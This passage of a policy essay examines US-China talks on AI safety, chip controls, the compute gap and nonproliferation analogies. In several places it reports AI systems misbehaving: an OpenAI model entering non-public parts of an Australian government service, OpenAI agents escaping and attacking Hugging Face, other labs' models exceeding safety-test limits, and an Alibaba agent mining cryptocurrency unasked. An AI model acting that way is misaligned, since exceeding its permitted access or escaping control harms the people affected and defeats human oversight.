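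A government also cannot share information it does not have. In June an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. Information Age reported that Australia's government did not hear about it until September. Australia is a US ally and still had to wait three months, so a channel to Beijing will need rules that make companies report quickly to their own government.

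### Do small steps lead to bigger ones?

The hotline between Washington and Moscow is the hopeful precedent. The two governments agreed to it in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear testing that August. In 1971 they promised to notify each other of nuclear accidents, and in 1972 they agreed to limit their missiles. But the hotline and the test ban followed the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened both governments, so the hotline may have been more an early sign of their new caution than a cause of the later agreements.

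China's record with emergency lines is less encouraging. After an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, American diplomats struggled for hours to get anyone in Beijing to take their calls. China cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022 to protest against Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence minister refused to speak to his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Beijing withdraws contact when relations are bad, which is when an incident channel would matter most.

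The AI dialogue could still lead to cooperation. Bessent expects the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), though China's summary of the September agreement does not list that subject. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks cooperation might start with non-sensitive technical information. The joint research on verification that Shih and colleagues discuss would then be a fairly small step. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) also want the two governments to start talking regularly before they need to.

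Trump has given some grounds for worrying that leaders will present talks as a substitute for limits. On the morning of the September summit, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026)).

Neither government was offering a deeper agreement that the September steps could have displaced. The more realistic danger is that the talks use up time. It would be normal for a diplomatic dialogue that meets every few months to spend a year defining an "incident," but AI could change a great deal in that year.

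### Chips, copying and a pact among partners

Both governments kept competing while they talked. On 8 September the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese AI companies of systematically extracting data from American models, probably with their government's knowledge. The technique, called distillation, involves training one model on another's answers. China's commerce ministry called distillation standard industry practice and threatened to retaliate if Washington punished Chinese companies. Anthropic then alleged that users from China's armed forces had entered weapons plans into its model, Claude.

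The United States tightened its chip controls in November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The new limits also cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent said the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the best that China could buy with a licence. He said Chinese companies were ordering few of them while China tried to build its own.

That same week, the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to a Financial Times report summarised in EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). A coalition that wanted to keep chips from holdouts would need this kind of cooperation among suppliers, but for now the partners are guarding against China.

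China has answered with a coalition of its own. In July it and 28 other countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. No major Western democracy has joined, but the group appeals to developing countries that don't want a few American companies to dominate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Beijing also keeps asking for looser chip controls, which it used to make a condition for any talks about AI. An adviser to the Chinese government says that condition may no longer be necessary, because Chinese companies have released a series of impressive models since April. If so, the controls give Washington less leverage than before, but talks have become easier to hold.

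### How far behind China is

*Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* puts China's computing power at about a seventh of America's. The gap between the two countries' best models is much smaller. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. Scher and colleagues put it at about six months. Both estimates of the lag predate the Chinese models released since April, and they provide little information about models that companies have not released.

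A sevenfold shortage of compute ought to cause a longer delay. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, making up a factor of seven takes 1.8 years. At the faster rate, a cut to a sixth each year, it takes 1.1 years. Chinese companies have probably done better than this partly because they can learn from American work, through published research and perhaps distillation. National totals are also a poor guide to how much compute each country puts into its best model.

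America's seven-month lead makes the terms of any limit contentious. If both countries stopped developing AI today, China would stay behind for as long as the agreement lasted, and Salib thinks it will never sign such an agreement. If they agreed on a ceiling at America's present level, China would reach it in about seven months and the United States would lose its lead. If both halved their pace, China would remain just as far behind in capability, but would need 14 months to reach America's present level. Slowing development therefore comes closest to preserving each side's current position and might be the easiest limit for both governments to accept, though it would be harder to verify than a stop.

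### The argument over slowing down

"We're leading China in AI," Trump said in September, and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology, and in Shenzhen he repeated his opposition to global rules (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people use in cyberattacks.

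If the United States stopped alone, China could close a seven-month gap in about seven months, but Amodei called for a global slowdown. The administration is also less hands-off in practice than Trump's language suggests. It runs a nominally voluntary review of new models before release, as Dylan Welch notes in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*.

Several company leaders want a deal. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that Trump and Xi should share a Nobel peace prize if they reached one, and said the text could be "like a one-page document". Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the UN Security Council that countries should start with small agreements everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify one another's promises, and then set up a global alert system. The United States and China have started with a version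 of the alert system and have not announced a ban or any verification.

Altman is right that a short text could state a shared aim, but it would leave out most of the difficult parts, including the definitions, the inspections and the response to cheating. Roytburg notes that strict testing and verification would suit companies as rich as OpenAI and Anthropic better than smaller rivals. That gives the richer companies a commercial reason to favour such rules, though it doesn't make the danger less real. Altman also said that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again, which weakens the usual claim that companies can't slow down.

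Trump objected to slowing down, while China objected most strongly to the restrictions in Amodei's plan. Besides the chip controls, Amodei wanted to block sales of chip-making equipment to China and crack down on distillation, smuggling and remote access to data centres. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Dropping the restrictions would make the plan more acceptable in Beijing but even less acceptable in Washington.

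At least some Chinese officials are concerned about the danger. Xue Lan, who heads the state's expert committee on AI, has said that models should not keep improving themselves without human involvement. In September, Xi said beside Trump that the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good. But in an essay that month, Chen Yixin, the intelligence chief, presented the United States as the main threat. He warned that "certain countries" could use American models to mass-produce cyber weapons, and he did not mention talks with Washington. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, was more conciliatory in November, when he said that both countries "stand to gain from cooperation and lose from confrontation" (Sedensky (2026), in *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties*).

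Many analysts expect distrust to prevent much cooperation. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, said before the September summit that he was "not that optimistic" about anything beyond a statement of principles, and that progress "might also need some accident or crisis". Seth Center, who led the American team in the 2024 talks, says that China's "scripted" diplomacy doesn't suit a subject that changes so quickly. Several Chinese agencies share responsibility for AI, so Americans struggle to work out whom to negotiate with. American officials allege that China sends spies even to informal meetings between academics and retired officials.

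Jiang had thought concrete joint steps unlikely, so the incident channel went a little further than he expected. The pessimists have been right so far about limits. Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami in mid-December for the fourth time this year, so a lack of contact between the leaders is no longer the obstacle.

### Threats they share

Officials and experts in both countries worry about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, hackers crippling essential services, and AI systems escaping control. AI systems have already escaped control on a small scale in both countries. Besides OpenAI's agents, models from Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot have acted outside the limits of their safety tests. Alibaba, another Chinese company, disclosed that one of its coding agents had mined cryptocurrency without being asked. After OpenAI's agents escaped, a Chinese internet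 regulator warned of "extreme loss of control".

The two governments have a more limited common interest in preventing misuse by outsiders, since neither gains if a cult builds a virus or a criminal gang shuts down hospitals. Bessent and Chen agree that AI-enabled cyberattacks are a danger, but Bessent blames Chinese models and Chen blames American ones. A joint effort would therefore have to cover models from both countries.

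Open-weight models make this harder because they are an important part of China's appeal to poorer countries, and Beijing would lose influence by restricting them. They also have defensive uses. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Security Council that when OpenAI's agents attacked his company, the safeguards on closed American models blocked his team from using them to respond. The team fought off the attack with an open Chinese model.

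### Would they restrain others together?

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar question about nuclear weapons. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty depended on collusion between the two superpowers. Each had reasons to let its allies acquire nuclear weapons, but both were better off if neither allowed it.

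Suppose a superpower gains 2 when its own ally gets the bomb and loses 5 when its rival's ally does. If both let their allies arm, each gets −3, compared with 0 if both hold back. But either would get 2 by letting its ally arm while the other held back, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. With a discount factor of 0.9 per quarter, the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain restraint if each side discovers the other's cheating within two years. A nuclear programme usually takes longer than that, so the superpowers had a reasonable chance of catching each other.

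The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons even when relations were poor. The United States dropped a plan for a shared NATO nuclear force that the Soviet Union feared would give West Germany access to the bomb. In 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test, and Western pressure helped to stop it. But when an American envoy asked Nikita Khrushchev in 1963 about China's nuclear programme, he showed no interest in joint action, and China tested a bomb the next year.

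The United States and China still share some interest in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. In September they agreed that Iran should keep its promise not to develop them. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also announced understandings on nuclear risks (Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026)). Such statements are easy to make without acting on them, as China's protection of North Korea shows, but they suggest that neither government wants more nuclear-armed states.

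An AI version of this collusion would let both countries keep their most advanced systems while stopping anyone else from building the same. It could appeal to both because neither would lose ground to the other. It would also be much easier to agree on than a mutual halt, and could remove many potential holdouts. But the two countries would still be racing each other, and the models that have escaped so far came from American and Chinese companies.

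Other countries would resent it, as many resent the NPT. Pakistan, a founding member of China's AI organization, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". China would find it awkward to enforce such measures against the countries it has been courting.

Cheating might also be harder to detect than it was with nuclear weapons, because a superpower could help a friendly state build advanced AI by renting it computing power or sending it a file, rather than by supplying reactors, fuel and engineers. Export controls would have to keep chips from countries that refuse to join, but they are now aimed mainly at China. Washington would first have to decide that it needed China's help in enforcing them more than it needed to hold China back.
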